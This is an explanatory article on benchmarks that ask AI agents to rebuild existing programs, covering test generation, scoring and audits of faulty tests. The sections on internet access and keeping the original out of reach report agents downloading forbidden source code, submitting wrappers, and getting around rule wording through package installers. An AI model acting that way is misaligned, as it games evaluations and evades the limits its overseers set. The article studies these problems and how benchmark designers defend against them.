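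The programs in ProgramBench range from 212 to 2,701,283 lines of code, with a median of 8,635. These figures depend heavily on what counts as the program's own code. Yang and colleagues put the PHP interpreter at 1.97 million lines in one place and 278,000 in another, where they exclude dependencies (other people's libraries that the program uses).

They also calculate a difficulty score for each program:

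difficulty = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of runtime dependencies) − 2

A program with 8,000 lines and three runtime dependencies (libraries it needs when it runs) scores about 3.9 + 0.6 − 2 = 2.5. Ten times as much code adds one point, and so does going from no dependencies to nine. Counting dependencies makes sense because an agent that can't download a library may have to write its own replacement. Programs that score below 2 are "easy" and those that score 4 or above are "hard", which gives 28 easy, 143 medium and 29 hard tasks.

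All nine models that Yang and colleagues tested did worse on medium tasks than on easy ones, and worse again on hard ones, so the formula does track difficulty to some degree. But it leaves out how well the documentation describes the program and how many quirks the program has. Choosing larger programs to raise the difficulty has the same problem, since a large program that follows a clear public standard could be easier to copy exactly than a small one with no standard.

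### What an agent can learn about jq

Suppose an agent has to rebuild jq and can use the manual, a running copy and some sample tests.

**The manual** gives the agent ideas about what to try. In jq, dividing one piece of text by another splits it, so `"a,b,c" / ","` gives the list `["a","b","c"]`. Hardly anyone would think to try this, but the manual explains it in a sentence. It also describes the built-in functions and the order in which jq sorts different kinds of value. Without the manual, the agent could still read jq's help text and use the `builtins` function to list the names of the others. But it would have to know that `builtins` exists, and a function's name often reveals little about what it does.

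**The running copy** supplies details that the manual leaves out. For example, if the agent asks for field `a` of the number 5, jq prints an error containing `Cannot index number with "a"`. A test that compares error messages exactly will fail a rebuilt version that prints "numbers have no fields", even though that message is just as useful to a user. The running copy also shows whether jq prints `1.0` as `1` or `1.0`, how it indents a list inside a list, and which exit code (a number that tells other programs whether a command succeeded) it returns after each kind of error. Without a running copy, the agent has to guess all of these.

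**The sample tests** are useful because somebody else chose the inputs. The agent could get the expected outputs itself by running jq. If thirty samples format dates and none uses jq's streaming mode for very large files, the agent has a good idea of where to spend its time. A sample might also combine three features that the agent had only tried separately. Without samples, as in ProgramBench, the agent has to cover the whole manual and think of the awkward combinations itself.

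A model probably knows jq from its training data, so it may already know roughly what the manual says. It would be easier to see what each of the three sources contributes with an unpublished program.

### Benchmarks without a running copy

In *RepoZero*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have agents rebuild software libraries in another programming language. The agent gets a description of what each function should do and four sample tests with the correct outputs. In the basic version of the task, it doesn't get a running copy of the original library, but the researchers also tried a setup where a second agent runs the original and reports any differences.

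People selected the original libraries for RepoZero, requiring each to give the same output every time, have no closed components, and be too complex to rebuild sensibly in a single file. The benchmark has 600 tasks, 400 from Python to JavaScript and 200 from C or C++ to Rust. That is three times as many as ProgramBench, but the counts aren't directly comparable because each RepoZero task comes from one test file that uses between 1 and 20 of a library's functions. An agent can probably pass a task without rebuilding the rest of the library.

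Other benchmarks replace the running copy with a more complete written specification. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets 22 tasks, most of them based on public standards, such as those for web addresses, ZIP files and HTML. One task is jq, which allows a useful comparison with ProgramBench. The SWE-AGI agent gets reference documents, a task statement that covers unusual cases and errors, a fixed list of function declarations, and 10% of the tests. It can't run jq, so it has to read closely instead of investigating the program as the ProgramBench agent must. A model could easily be better at one of these than the other.

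For each of 17 projects, *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an empty folder, a requirements document and an "interface contract" that fixes the names and inputs of everything the tests will use. The agent gets no running copy of the program and no tests. One project reads files in TOML, a format for program settings. Its requirements include letting users supply their own method for converting decimal numbers without affecting whole numbers. The contract gives the exact names of the function and the option.

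With this approach, somebody has to write down every behaviour the tests check. If the specification leaves out one rule, an agent can do everything it was asked and still fail. Zero2Repo used language models to draft each specification from the original project's code, documentation and tests, followed by up to four rounds of review and correction per task. Giving the agent a running copy of the program avoids most of this work, because the agent can run it to see the correct behaviour.

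Researchers still have a good reason to withhold the running copy when they want to test the documents. *The Code of Theseus* (2026) had agents rebuild 29 Python libraries from design documents recovered from the original code. In one condition the agent got only a short statement of the library's purpose, and in the other it got the requirements and architecture as well. An agent with a running copy could have worked out much of the missing information, which would have made the documents look less useful than they were.

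In *SWE-Recreation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) went to the opposite extreme and gave the agent a running copy with no manual. The agent has to rebuild one of 54 websites or Android apps after using it as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking or tapping, and typing. It may miss a feature or misunderstand what it sees before it has written any code. They also had to decide what to include from each product, since one computer can't reproduce the other users of a social network. They excluded payments, live data and features that several people use together, and their list of special cases for the 28 websites has 438 entries.

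| Benchmark | What the agent rebuilds | Running copy | Written material | Tests the agent can see | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 200 programs | Yes, run-only | User documentation | None | Agent's choice |
| MirrorCode | 25 command-line programs | Yes, run-only | Documentation | About two-thirds | One of six, fixed for each task |
| RepoZero | Parts of libraries, in 600 tasks | Not in the basic version | Function descriptions | Four | JavaScript or Rust |
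| SWE-AGI | 22 systems, mostly from public standards | No | Standards, task statement, function declarations | 10% | MoonBit |
| Zero2Repo | 17 projects | No | Requirements and interface contract | None | Same as the original |
| *The Code of Theseus* | 29 libraries | No | Statement of purpose, with or without design documents; list of required names | 30% | Python |
| SWE-Recreation | 54 websites and apps | Yes, through the screen only | None | None | Free for websites, fixed tools for Android |

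### Which language the agent writes in

Yang and colleagues want to test design, so they let ProgramBench agents choose the programming language, which is one of the first design decisions. The agents chose Python in 36% of runs, although almost all the original programs are written in Rust, Go, C or C++.

MirrorCode prescribes the language the agent must write in. Each of the 22 public programs is set as six tasks, one per language, for a total of 132. The leaderboard uses two languages per program, generally Go and Ada. Go is popular, so models have been trained on a lot of it. They have been trained on far less Ada, which is used mainly in aviation, defence and other fields where software failures are dangerous. If an agent can rebuild a program in Go but not in Ada, it evidently understands what the program does but has trouble writing Ada.

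SWE-AGI uses only MoonBit, a new language with little published code, so that the model can't simply recall a similar program. But when an agent fails, the results don't show whether it struggled with the specification or the unfamiliar language. MirrorCode pairs a common language with a rare one, which is more informative.

RepoZero requires agents to switch languages partly to stop them from reproducing code they remember. This prevents word-for-word copying, but a model that remembers a Python library could still translate it into JavaScript, much as Lattner suspected Claude of translating parts of existing compilers into Rust.

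Yang and colleagues tried a similar rule on ProgramBench by banning models from using the original program's language. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored noticeably lower, all three GPT models scored 4.2% higher, and the others hardly changed. The researchers suggest that models are poor at choosing the language that suits them, so the ban may have led some of them to a better one. Because the rule clearly does more than block copying, the change in scores is hard to use as a measure of how much copying there was.

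### Internet access and when to stop

ProgramBench and MirrorCode both block the agent's internet access. In an early trial of ProgramBench with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the project and downloaded its source code from GitHub. Blocking access prevents this, but it also stops the agent from downloading ordinary libraries that a human programmer would routinely use.

Zero2Repo is designed to let the agent use libraries but not existing solutions. It makes code-hosting sites unreachable and sets the package installer to refuse the original project. SWE-AGI allows web searches, on the grounds that they won't turn up much similar MoonBit code. The scarcity of MoonBit code is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since an agent could look up jq's C source and translate it.

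A ProgramBench run ends after six hours or 1,000 steps, but in 98.1% of runs the agent submitted its program before reaching either limit. It had no tests to check against, so it had to judge for itself whether the program was finished. That judgement was wrong every time in the original experiments, since no model produced a perfect copy of any program.

On MirrorCode's leaderboard, an agent has up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, and it can check the visible tests at any time. Adamczewski thinks a precise task helps agents keep going for so long because they can track their progress. For example, an agent that passes 700 of 1,000 visible tests can tell that it has more to do and which tests to look at next.

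Zero2Repo's agents have two hours and are told nothing about the hidden tests. SWE-AGI's agents can submit their work repeatedly, and each time they learn whether it passed the hidden tests. This feedback gives them more help than they get from the 10% of tests they can see, because they never have to decide for themselves that a program is finished.

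## Writing the tests and turning results into a score

When an agent hands in its version of jq, the harness runs hundreds or thousands of commands and checks the results against what the original jq does. Nobody reads the code to judge its quality. The score therefore depends on who chose the commands, how much of each result the tests check, and how the designer combines the passes and failures into one number.

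### Where the tests come from

Epoch AI takes MirrorCode's tests from the original program's test suite, real-world data, and inputs written with the help of a language model.

A project's own tests are valuable because developers often add them in response to bug reports, so the tests cover mistakes that programmers really make. But Yang and colleagues found that the large majority of the tests in the ProgramBench projects were unit tests, which call the program's internal functions by name and so don't work on a rebuilt version. Only 20.5% of ProgramBench's tests come from the original projects, and an agent wrote the rest.

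Real data shows what people use a program for. For gotree, the bioinformatics toolkit in MirrorCode, real data could be evolutionary trees from published research. But such data probably tests the popular features repeatedly and rarely tests the obscure ones.

Invented inputs can fill those gaps. An agent thinks of a command, and the reference program supplies the answer. This is cheap, but it also makes every bug in the original correct. If the original `cal` wrongly printed 29 days for February 1900, a rebuilt version that printed 28 would fail. (Without a working program, somebody has to write the tests from a specification, which is much slower.)

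The two benchmarks also differ in how they check a result. In MirrorCode, the rebuilt program's output and error messages must match the original's exactly. ProgramBench's tests are short Python scripts, and the agent that wrote each one chose what it checks. One test for the database DuckDB loads a table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200, asks for the names with values over 150, and checks that "Bob" appears in the output and "Alice" doesn't. A rebuilt DuckDB that drew the borders of its results table wrongly would pass this test but fail under MirrorCode's rule. Exact comparison is simple and rules out lax checks, but a single stray space counts as a failure. ProgramBench's method is more flexible, but somebody has to make sure that each test checks enough.

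### How ProgramBench generates its tests

Yang and colleagues first tried asking an agent for a complete test suite in one go, which produced about 28 tests per program. Six separate requests, each on a topic such as help text or configuration files, raised that to 52. They got far more from a loop:

1. The agent reads the source code, documentation and existing tests, then writes new tests and copies in any suitable ones from the project.
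2. It runs the tests and measures *line coverage*, the percentage of lines in the program's source code that run at least once during testing.
3. It finds lines that never ran and writes tests to reach them.
4. A *linter*, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code, flags tests with weak checks. The agent revises those, along with any tests that the original program fails.
5. Once coverage is high enough, the researchers discard every remaining test that the original doesn't pass reliably. They also discard every test that a dummy program, which is obviously wrong, can pass.

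This process produced 248,853 tests, spread very unevenly across the programs. The median program has 770 tests, and the counts range from 224 to 14,645.

The dummy program is necessary because line coverage only shows which code ran. Suppose one line in `cal` decides whether a century year is a leap year. A test that runs `cal 2 1900` covers that line, but a rebuilt version that never gives a century year a leap day would still pass. Only a test such as `cal 2 2000` would expose the mistake. A test that runs `cal 2 1900` and checks only that the program finished without an error covers the same lines and would catch almost nothing.

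The *dummy pass rate* is the percentage of tests passed by the dummy program, which does nothing useful. It averaged 18.5% without the linter and the other quality checks, and 3.7% with them. The researchers then removed the tests that the dummy still passed.

The linter has 21 rules. For example, it flags tests that accept either of two answers and tests that write their own answer file and then compare the result with it. One flagged test checked a list by looking for an asterisk somewhere in the output. The stricter tests lowered the scores of four leading models by 20 to 30 percentage points without changing their order. The dummy pass rate fell by only 15 points, so the new tests must also have caught mistakes in serious attempts.

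Some weak tests probably remain. The linter is supposed to flag any test that checks for fewer than 15 characters of text, yet the DuckDB example checks for "Bob". The final step keeps a flagged test as long as the dummy fails it.

### How much of each program the tests reach

In a sample of 100 projects, the generated suites covered 79.7% of lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. This comparison favours the agent, because it was aiming for high coverage and the developers mostly weren't. Yang and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using 12 projects whose developers maintain a dedicated behavioural suite, which tests the program from the outside. For these they report average coverage of 62.2% for the generated tests and 66.1% for the developers' tests.

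The first of those two figures appears to be a mistake, since the paper's results for the 12 individual projects average 64.5%. The developers' tests still cover slightly more code on average, but the gaps on individual projects can be large. On Atlas, a tool for managing databases, the generated tests covered 54% of the code and the developers' tests 28%. On Typst, which typesets documents, the generated tests covered 66% and the developers' tests 85%. The paper describes the generated suites as within 10 points of the developers' on all but two projects, but its figures show four that trail by more than that.

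Coverage is lowest for Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code. Its generated tests run only 13% of its lines. An agent could leave out a large part of Doxygen and still get full marks, so a perfect score on that task would mean much less than a perfect score on jq, where coverage is 82%. Publishing each program's coverage next to its benchmark results would help.

### Why agents don't see all the tests

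Epoch AI hides about a third of MirrorCode's tests and Yang and colleagues hide all of ProgramBench's, so a lookup table can't get a perfect score on either. It could pass the other two-thirds of MirrorCode's tests, but it would get no credit because Epoch AI counts a task as solved only when every test passes. If a benchmark showed agents the same share of its tests and scored them on the share passed, a lookup table would score about 66%, so the benchmark would have to leave the visible tests out of the score.

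Hidden tests also catch a milder problem, which can occur even when an agent isn't trying to cheat. An agent might see `cal 2 1900` fail and add a special case for 1900, when the real rule also covers 1800 and 2100. The visible test would then pass, but a hidden test for 2100 would still fail.

### Three scores for the same run

A designer can report the share of tests that pass, the percentage of tasks that are *almost resolved* (in ProgramBench, at least 95% of the tests pass), or the percentage that are *fully resolved* (every test passes). These are some of the results from ProgramBench's launch in May 2026:

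| Model | Average share of tests passed | Almost resolved | Fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.2% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues treat "fully resolved" as the main score, but here it can't separate the best model from the worst. Opus 4.7 ranks first on "almost resolved", though it leads Opus 4.6 by only one task out of 200. Opus 4.6 ranks first on the share of tests passed, which is the only one of the three scores that distinguishes GPT-5.4 from GPT-5 mini.

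If Yang and colleagues counted passed tests across the whole benchmark, the program with 14,645 tests would matter 19 times as much as the median program, so they calculate the share of tests passed for each program and then average the shares. Within a program, though, a feature with 300 tests still counts 100 times as much as a feature with three, so a score of 52% doesn't mean that 52% of the program works. Yang and colleagues warn that one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and that the share is only useful for comparing models.

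### Why a perfect score is so hard to get

If each test is independent and the agent has the same chance *p* of passing each one, its chance of passing all *n* tests is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For ProgramBench's smallest, median and largest suites, this gives:

| Chance of passing each test | 224 tests | 770 tests | 14,645 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 0.04% | Practically zero |
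| 99.9% | 80% | 46% | Practically zero |
| 99.99% | 98% | 93% | 23% |

If an agent has a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the results are independent, it would get a perfect score about once in 2,300 attempts. At 99.9%, it would get one almost half the time. This improvement barely changes the share of tests passed but greatly raises the fully resolved score. An agent can therefore improve for a long time while its main score stays at zero.

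The "almost resolved" score also rises sharply over a narrow range of pass rates, but that range is lower. By the same reasoning, an agent with a 93% chance of passing each of 770 tests would reach the 95% threshold less than 2% of the time, and an agent with a 97% chance would reach it nearly always.

Real failures aren't independent, because many tests depend on the same code. If `cal` starts every month on the wrong weekday, nearly every test fails at once. Suppose the 770 tests fall into ten groups of 77, each group depends on one feature, and the agent has a 99% chance of getting each feature right. It still passes 99% of tests on average, but its chance of a perfect score is 90% instead of 0.04%.

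Differences in difficulty between tests have the opposite effect, making a perfect score less likely for the same average. If the agent is certain to pass 769 tests and has a 23% chance on the last one, its average is 99.9%, but it gets a perfect score only 23% of the time, instead of the 46% expected if it had a 99.9% chance on every test. The table therefore shows why a perfect score is hard to get on a long test suite, but it isn't a reliable way to predict a model's score.

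One ProgramBench result shows how strongly failures can cluster. A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post criticizing the benchmark, noticed that Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.5% on one task and Opus 4.7 only 2.9%, and concluded that something must be broken. If so, the fault could easily be in Opus 4.7's program. A program that doesn't compile, or crashes whenever it starts, fails almost every test, however good the rest of its code is.

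### Was gotree solved?

Epoch AI says Claude Opus 4.7 solved gotree, but notes in a footnote that the best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. It accepts that this isn't strictly a solution and calls the result near-perfect.

The program passes 99.95% of the tests, so the task would be almost resolved under ProgramBench's rule. But because it doesn't pass them all, it gets the same score on MirrorCode's official measure as a program that crashes on startup. That score seems a poor description of a toolkit with more than 40 commands, nearly all of which appear to work. Still, if a researcher's trees carry dates, the failure could spoil an analysis without any warning.

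*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests giving tests different weights, such as 100 for an important one and 1 for an obscure feature. This would give gotree a sensible score, but somebody would have to decide what is important, and Yang and colleagues had already found such judgements too subjective when they tried to separate meaningful behaviour from accidents. The post also suggests checking whether software that relies on the original still works with the copy, which is more promising. For gotree, that could mean running biologists' existing scripts with the rebuilt version. Carlini did something similar when he used his compiler to build Linux. This approach also weights features by how much people use them.

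Perfection matters more for some programs than others. A compiler that mistranslates one program in 2,000 is dangerous because its users may never find out which program it was. For most command-line tools, the simplest solution is to report the fully resolved score together with the number of tests each near miss failed, so readers can see that gotree failed only one test.

### When the tests are wrong

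A single faulty test can also make a task impossible under the strict score. Suppose one in every 1,000 of ProgramBench's tests is unfair, and the unfair ones are scattered at random. A program with 770 tests would then have only a 46% chance of having no unfair tests, so more than half of such tasks would be impossible to fully resolve. The same faults would lower an agent's share of tests passed by about 0.1%.

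Two audits by OpenAI show how common faulty tests can be, even in a benchmark that people have already checked. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that experts picked from the original SWE-bench in 2024 to exclude unfair ones. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of those tasks (59.4%).

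In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict about how the agent wrote its fix. One task is to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the task description. The description of one task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one bug, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two.

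The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, which are the most likely to have faulty tests. But if the 82 tasks with faulty tests are impossible and the other 418 are all fair, the highest score a model can honestly reach on the whole benchmark is 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI had been wondering why progress had slowed, and the faulty tests could explain much of the slowdown.

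OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July after auditing the new benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Agents with a researcher checking their work judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken.

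This audit also counted tests that were too easy. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, but the agents found it in only 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and an incomplete fix that passes the tests isn't recorded as a failure.

Most reconstruction benchmarks avoid the `get_annotation` problem, because tests that run a program from the outside don't use its function names. But the tests can still check behaviour that the agent had no reasonable way to find. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives the example of seqtk, a tool for working with biological sequences. The tests use two seqtk subcommands, one of them `kfreq`, that are missing from the agent's documentation. The agent could run `kfreq` in its copy of seqtk, but only if it guessed that the command existed.

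ProgramBench's method makes this kind of fault likely. The agent that writes the tests can read the source code and has instructions to cover every line, so it will find undocumented commands and write tests for them. Yang and colleagues report that they checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented subcommand. If the post is right about seqtk, their check missed at least one program with such a test.

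### Telling a limit in the tests from a limit in the models

When scores stop rising, the simplest check is to run the original program through the whole test suite again. If it fails a test, the test is wrong. ProgramBench does this while building each suite, but some faults appear only later. For example, `cal` with no arguments prints the current month, so a test recorded in May would pass ten times in a row that day and then fail in June. The reader of *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* who noticed the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 was also alarmed to find that one task had 79 tests, about 10% of its total, marked as ignored because the original failed them. It is mostly good that those tests no longer count, but they show that the agent writes many bad tests, and running the original can't catch unfair tests that the original passes.

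The next step is to compare which tests different models fail. Yang and colleagues published their attempts, with results for 12 models on individual tasks, which is enough to start. If the strong models all fail different tests, the limit is probably in the models, but a test that they all fail while passing the tests around it should be checked for errors. Several versions of gotree apparently failed the same one of 2,001 tests, which would be a strange coincidence if failures were random.

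A shared failure doesn't prove that a test is unfair, because some behaviour is hard to copy. The reviewer has to check whether the agent could have learned the correct answer from the manual, the help text, or an experiment that a sensible programmer might try. For seqtk, the reviewer can tell the agent that `kfreq` exists and rerun the task. If the agent now passes the `kfreq` tests, it could already write the code and was only missing the name.

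A human attempt would be useful too, but Yang and colleagues didn't run a formal one. If a good programmer with plenty of time gets stuck on the same tests as the models, there is more reason to suspect the tests.

According to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), every model scored zero on ProgramBench at launch, but GPT-5.5 fully resolved one task a week later. This shows that at least one of the benchmark's test suites can be passed, but it doesn't show whether the other 199 can be.

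Agents can now do much of the checking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each task in a benchmark for gaps in the instructions, hidden requirements in the computer setup and weak grading. Somebody then has to act on the findings. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight for the latest version, 4.0. The new version number matters because a higher score on the repaired tests doesn't necessarily mean the model is better.

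Scores above the supposed limit also need an explanation. Newer models score about 96% on SWE-bench Verified, well above the 83.6% limit that the audit implies. If that figure covers all 500 tasks, they must have passed at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. On SWE-bench Pro, the best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), although the agents' review found only 531 that weren't broken. Some of the extra passes on Pro will have come from tests that were too easy, but the agents found only about 30 such tasks.

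Good guesses may account for some of the rest. OpenAI found another explanation, the model's memory, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the nearly impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1.

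## Checking what a passing program proves

If an agent rebuilds jq and passes every hidden test, its program evidently behaves like jq on the tested inputs. But the agent may have found and copied jq's source code, or the model may have remembered the code from training. Even if the agent worked everything out for itself, the program may be too slow to use or too badly organised for anyone to change.

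### What agents did with internet access

To find out how often agents copy when they can, Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted internet access on ProgramBench but still told them not to cheat. Nine language models then judged the record of each run, looking for two violations: obtaining source code, and submitting a *wrapper*, a program that just passes each command on to the original. A run counted as cheating if at least five of the nine judges found a violation.

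The judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%. Source code lookups made up 79% to 95% of the violations, depending on the model. The fourth model, GPT-5 mini, cheated on only 1% of tasks, but it may have stopped before looking for the source. In the main experiment it took about 15 steps per task, compared with 475 for Sonnet 4.6.

These percentages are rough, because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. Some of the disagreement was about what should count as cheating. On a task called handlr, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that handlr uses, which was already on the machine, but not the code of handlr itself. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't. On another task, the same model downloaded the project's public documentation, and four judges called that cheating and five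 didn't. One changed vote would have reversed either result. The figure for Opus 4.6 is the least certain, because the judges split more often on its tasks than on Sonnet 4.6's.

Agents have found similar shortcuts when asked to change existing software. In a 2025 study, METR had to discard several runs because the agent had found the human programmer's solution on GitHub. Yang and colleagues also mention agents on SWE-bench Verified that went to a later version of the project in which the bug was already fixed. The benchmark's maintainers blocked this in October 2025.

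### Keeping the original out of reach

Yang and colleagues first tried to deal with copying by describing the forbidden behaviour in more detail and penalising it afterwards. The more capable models found ways around the wording, such as getting the source through a package installer instead of from GitHub. Sometimes the models couldn't tell what the rules allowed. While rebuilding FFmpeg, Sonnet 4.6 hesitated over whether it could download a library that FFmpeg's developers keep in FFmpeg's repository. Yang and colleagues eventually cut off internet access, which was probably the right decision because it meant nobody had to interpret the rules or trust a panel of judges.

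The agent still has a working copy of the original program, so it could try to submit that. Epoch AI prevents this in MirrorCode by copying the agent's code to a separate, isolated sandbox that doesn't contain the original. A wrapper around the original fails there because it has nothing to call. The harness then compares the program's output with that of the original, and it does this outside the agent's environment so the agent can't interfere with the scoring. ProgramBench deletes any copies of the original before running the tests. Removing GCC before testing would likewise have exposed the C compiler's calls to it.

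Epoch AI also tested whether agents could get a high score by cheating when told to, and none succeeded with the current setup. This is good evidence about the models it tried, but a more capable model might find a weakness that they missed. Some of the runs are therefore still worth reading, especially when a score jumps unexpectedly. Yang and colleagues publish complete recordings of ProgramBench runs, so outsiders can read them too.

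### Whether the model remembered the program

A model without internet access can still use what it learned in training. Most of these programs are open source, and Epoch AI accepts that models have probably seen their code.

Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of it and failed to rebuild some that did. So memorisation detectable by the screen is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

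The screen doesn't show how much memory helped. Models probably remember famous programs best, and many of those are large, so an agent could get a lot of help from memory and still fail because of the program's size. Epoch AI would need to compare remembered and unremembered programs of similar difficulty to measure the help, and 25 programs are probably too few for that. A model may also know how a program behaves without remembering its code, which would save it a lot of experimenting.

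Epoch AI hasn't published MirrorCode's tasks for three of its programs, so developers can't train a model on those tasks directly. But if the original programs are public, the model may still have seen their source code.

In the ProgramBench experiment that banned the original's programming language, only Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, and the GPT models improved. If models got most of their passes by reciting the original code, all of them should have done much worse. Even without the ban, half of all runs used a different language from the original, so those agents can't have been copying word for word, though they could have translated code they remembered. The two Opus models may have lost the benefit of memorised code, or just switched to a less suitable language. Across all the models, the share of programs in Python rose from 36% to 51% under the ban.

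Press (2026), one of the creators of ProgramBench, argues that scores near 0% at launch show that models haven't memorised the answers. This is a good argument that models can't recite entire programs, but a weaker one against partial memorisation, which the strict score would not show. Opus 4.6 passed about half of the tests on average, and memorisation could have helped with some of those.

Low early scores on a benchmark also don't rule out memorisation in later ones. Scores on SWE-bench started below 2% too, but according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, by 2026 scores on the checked version increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

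A more direct test would be to change the reference program. In the `cal` example, a designer could move the eleven-day gap from September 1752 to September 1753 and record the tests from the altered version. An agent that learns from its working copy will reproduce the change if it finds it, while one that relies on memory will leave the gap in 1752 and fail the tests that cover it. Twenty such small changes, spread across a program like jq, would give a rough measure of how much the agent relies on its prior knowledge of the program. They wouldn't reveal memorised code in the unchanged parts.

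### The argument over "clean-room"

Carlini called his C compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access while writing it. In a traditional clean room, programmers who have never seen the original code write a new version from a description of what the program does. They can then show that they didn't copy it.

Claude doesn't meet that condition. In his review for Modular, Lattner says that LLVM and GCC were clearly in the training data, but he thinks it is ridiculous to criticise the compiler for that, since he learned from GCC himself when he was building Clang. This is a reasonable defence of learning from earlier work, but it doesn't make the clean-room label accurate, because a programmer who had studied GCC closely wouldn't normally qualify to write a clean-room copy of it either.

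antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, tried a similar experiment under conditions that he thinks better deserve the name. He had Claude Code write an emulator for the Z80, the processor in many home computers of the 1980s. But there are plenty of public Z80 emulators too, and no procedure during the run can undo the model's training. For a benchmark, it is clearer to say that the agent had no access to the source code while it worked. That is something the designer can guarantee, and it doesn't imply anything about what the model remembers.

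### Whether the program works beyond its tests

An agent that writes all the code itself may still produce a program that works on the tests and little else. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) looked for this problem in Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote under a developer's supervision and had checked against only a small set of standard programs.

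Rinard tested the last stage of the compiler with 8,200 random sequences of processor instructions. For each one, he compared the result predicted by Axon's model of the processor with the result on a real processor. Of these sequences, 82% exposed a defect. An agent removed all of the defects with five repairs, for about $19 in total, and the next 4,600 sequences exposed none. A single mistake can break many programs but take only a few lines to fix. For example, one defect made the compiler always write the same register (a storage slot in the processor) into certain instructions, whichever register the program needed.

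Rinard concludes that the agent had made isolated mistakes and hadn't tailored the compiler to its tests. Regehr found something similar with Anthropic's compiler, where 11 fixes were enough to stop the miscompilations he was finding. Both results suggest that it is useful to count repairs as well as failures, because a program that fails most new tests may have only a few faults. Rinard's evidence is weaker because a coding agent also wrote the test generator, so the tests could miss mistakes that stem from the same misunderstanding in the compiler.

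Designers of reconstruction benchmarks can easily run a similar check by comparing the rebuilt program with the reference program on new inputs after the agent has finished.

### Speed, memory and security

ProgramBench and MirrorCode compare programs' behavior, not their efficiency. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a rebuilt program could pass while being orders of magnitude slower than the original or using far more memory. This concern is realistic, since the C compiler produced slow code. Agents on ProgramBench also wrote many of their programs in Python, which is usually much slower than the compiled languages of the originals.

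Measuring speed wouldn't be difficult. The harness could run the original and the rebuilt program on the same machine and report the ratio of their times. It could also fail any rebuilt program that takes, say, more than ten times as long as the original. A limit this generous would allow for random variation between runs and still catch programs too slow to use.

Security is harder to test, because a decompression tool might handle every ordinary file correctly and still let an attacker take over the computer with a specially made one. ProgramBench includes some tests with bad input, such as one that changes a single byte in a compressed file and checks that zstd, a compression tool, detects the damage. But accidental damage is much easier to detect than a deliberate attack. The original program's developers may also have spent years fixing security holes that users and researchers reported,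 and tests of normal behaviour won't show whether the rebuilt version has the same holes.

### How rebuilt code differs from the original

Yang and colleagues compared the agents' source code with the originals for the 207 of 1,800 runs whose programs passed at least 75% of their tests. The median rebuilt program had 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the original.

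The agents also wrote far fewer functions, and their functions were longer on average:

| Model | Functions in the original | Functions in the rebuilt version | Average length in the original | Average length in the rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 lines | 29 lines |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 lines | 35 lines |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 lines | 42 lines |
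| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 lines | 26 lines |

The figures for the originals vary because each model did well on a different set of programs. They are all medians, so they describe typical programs and not totals.

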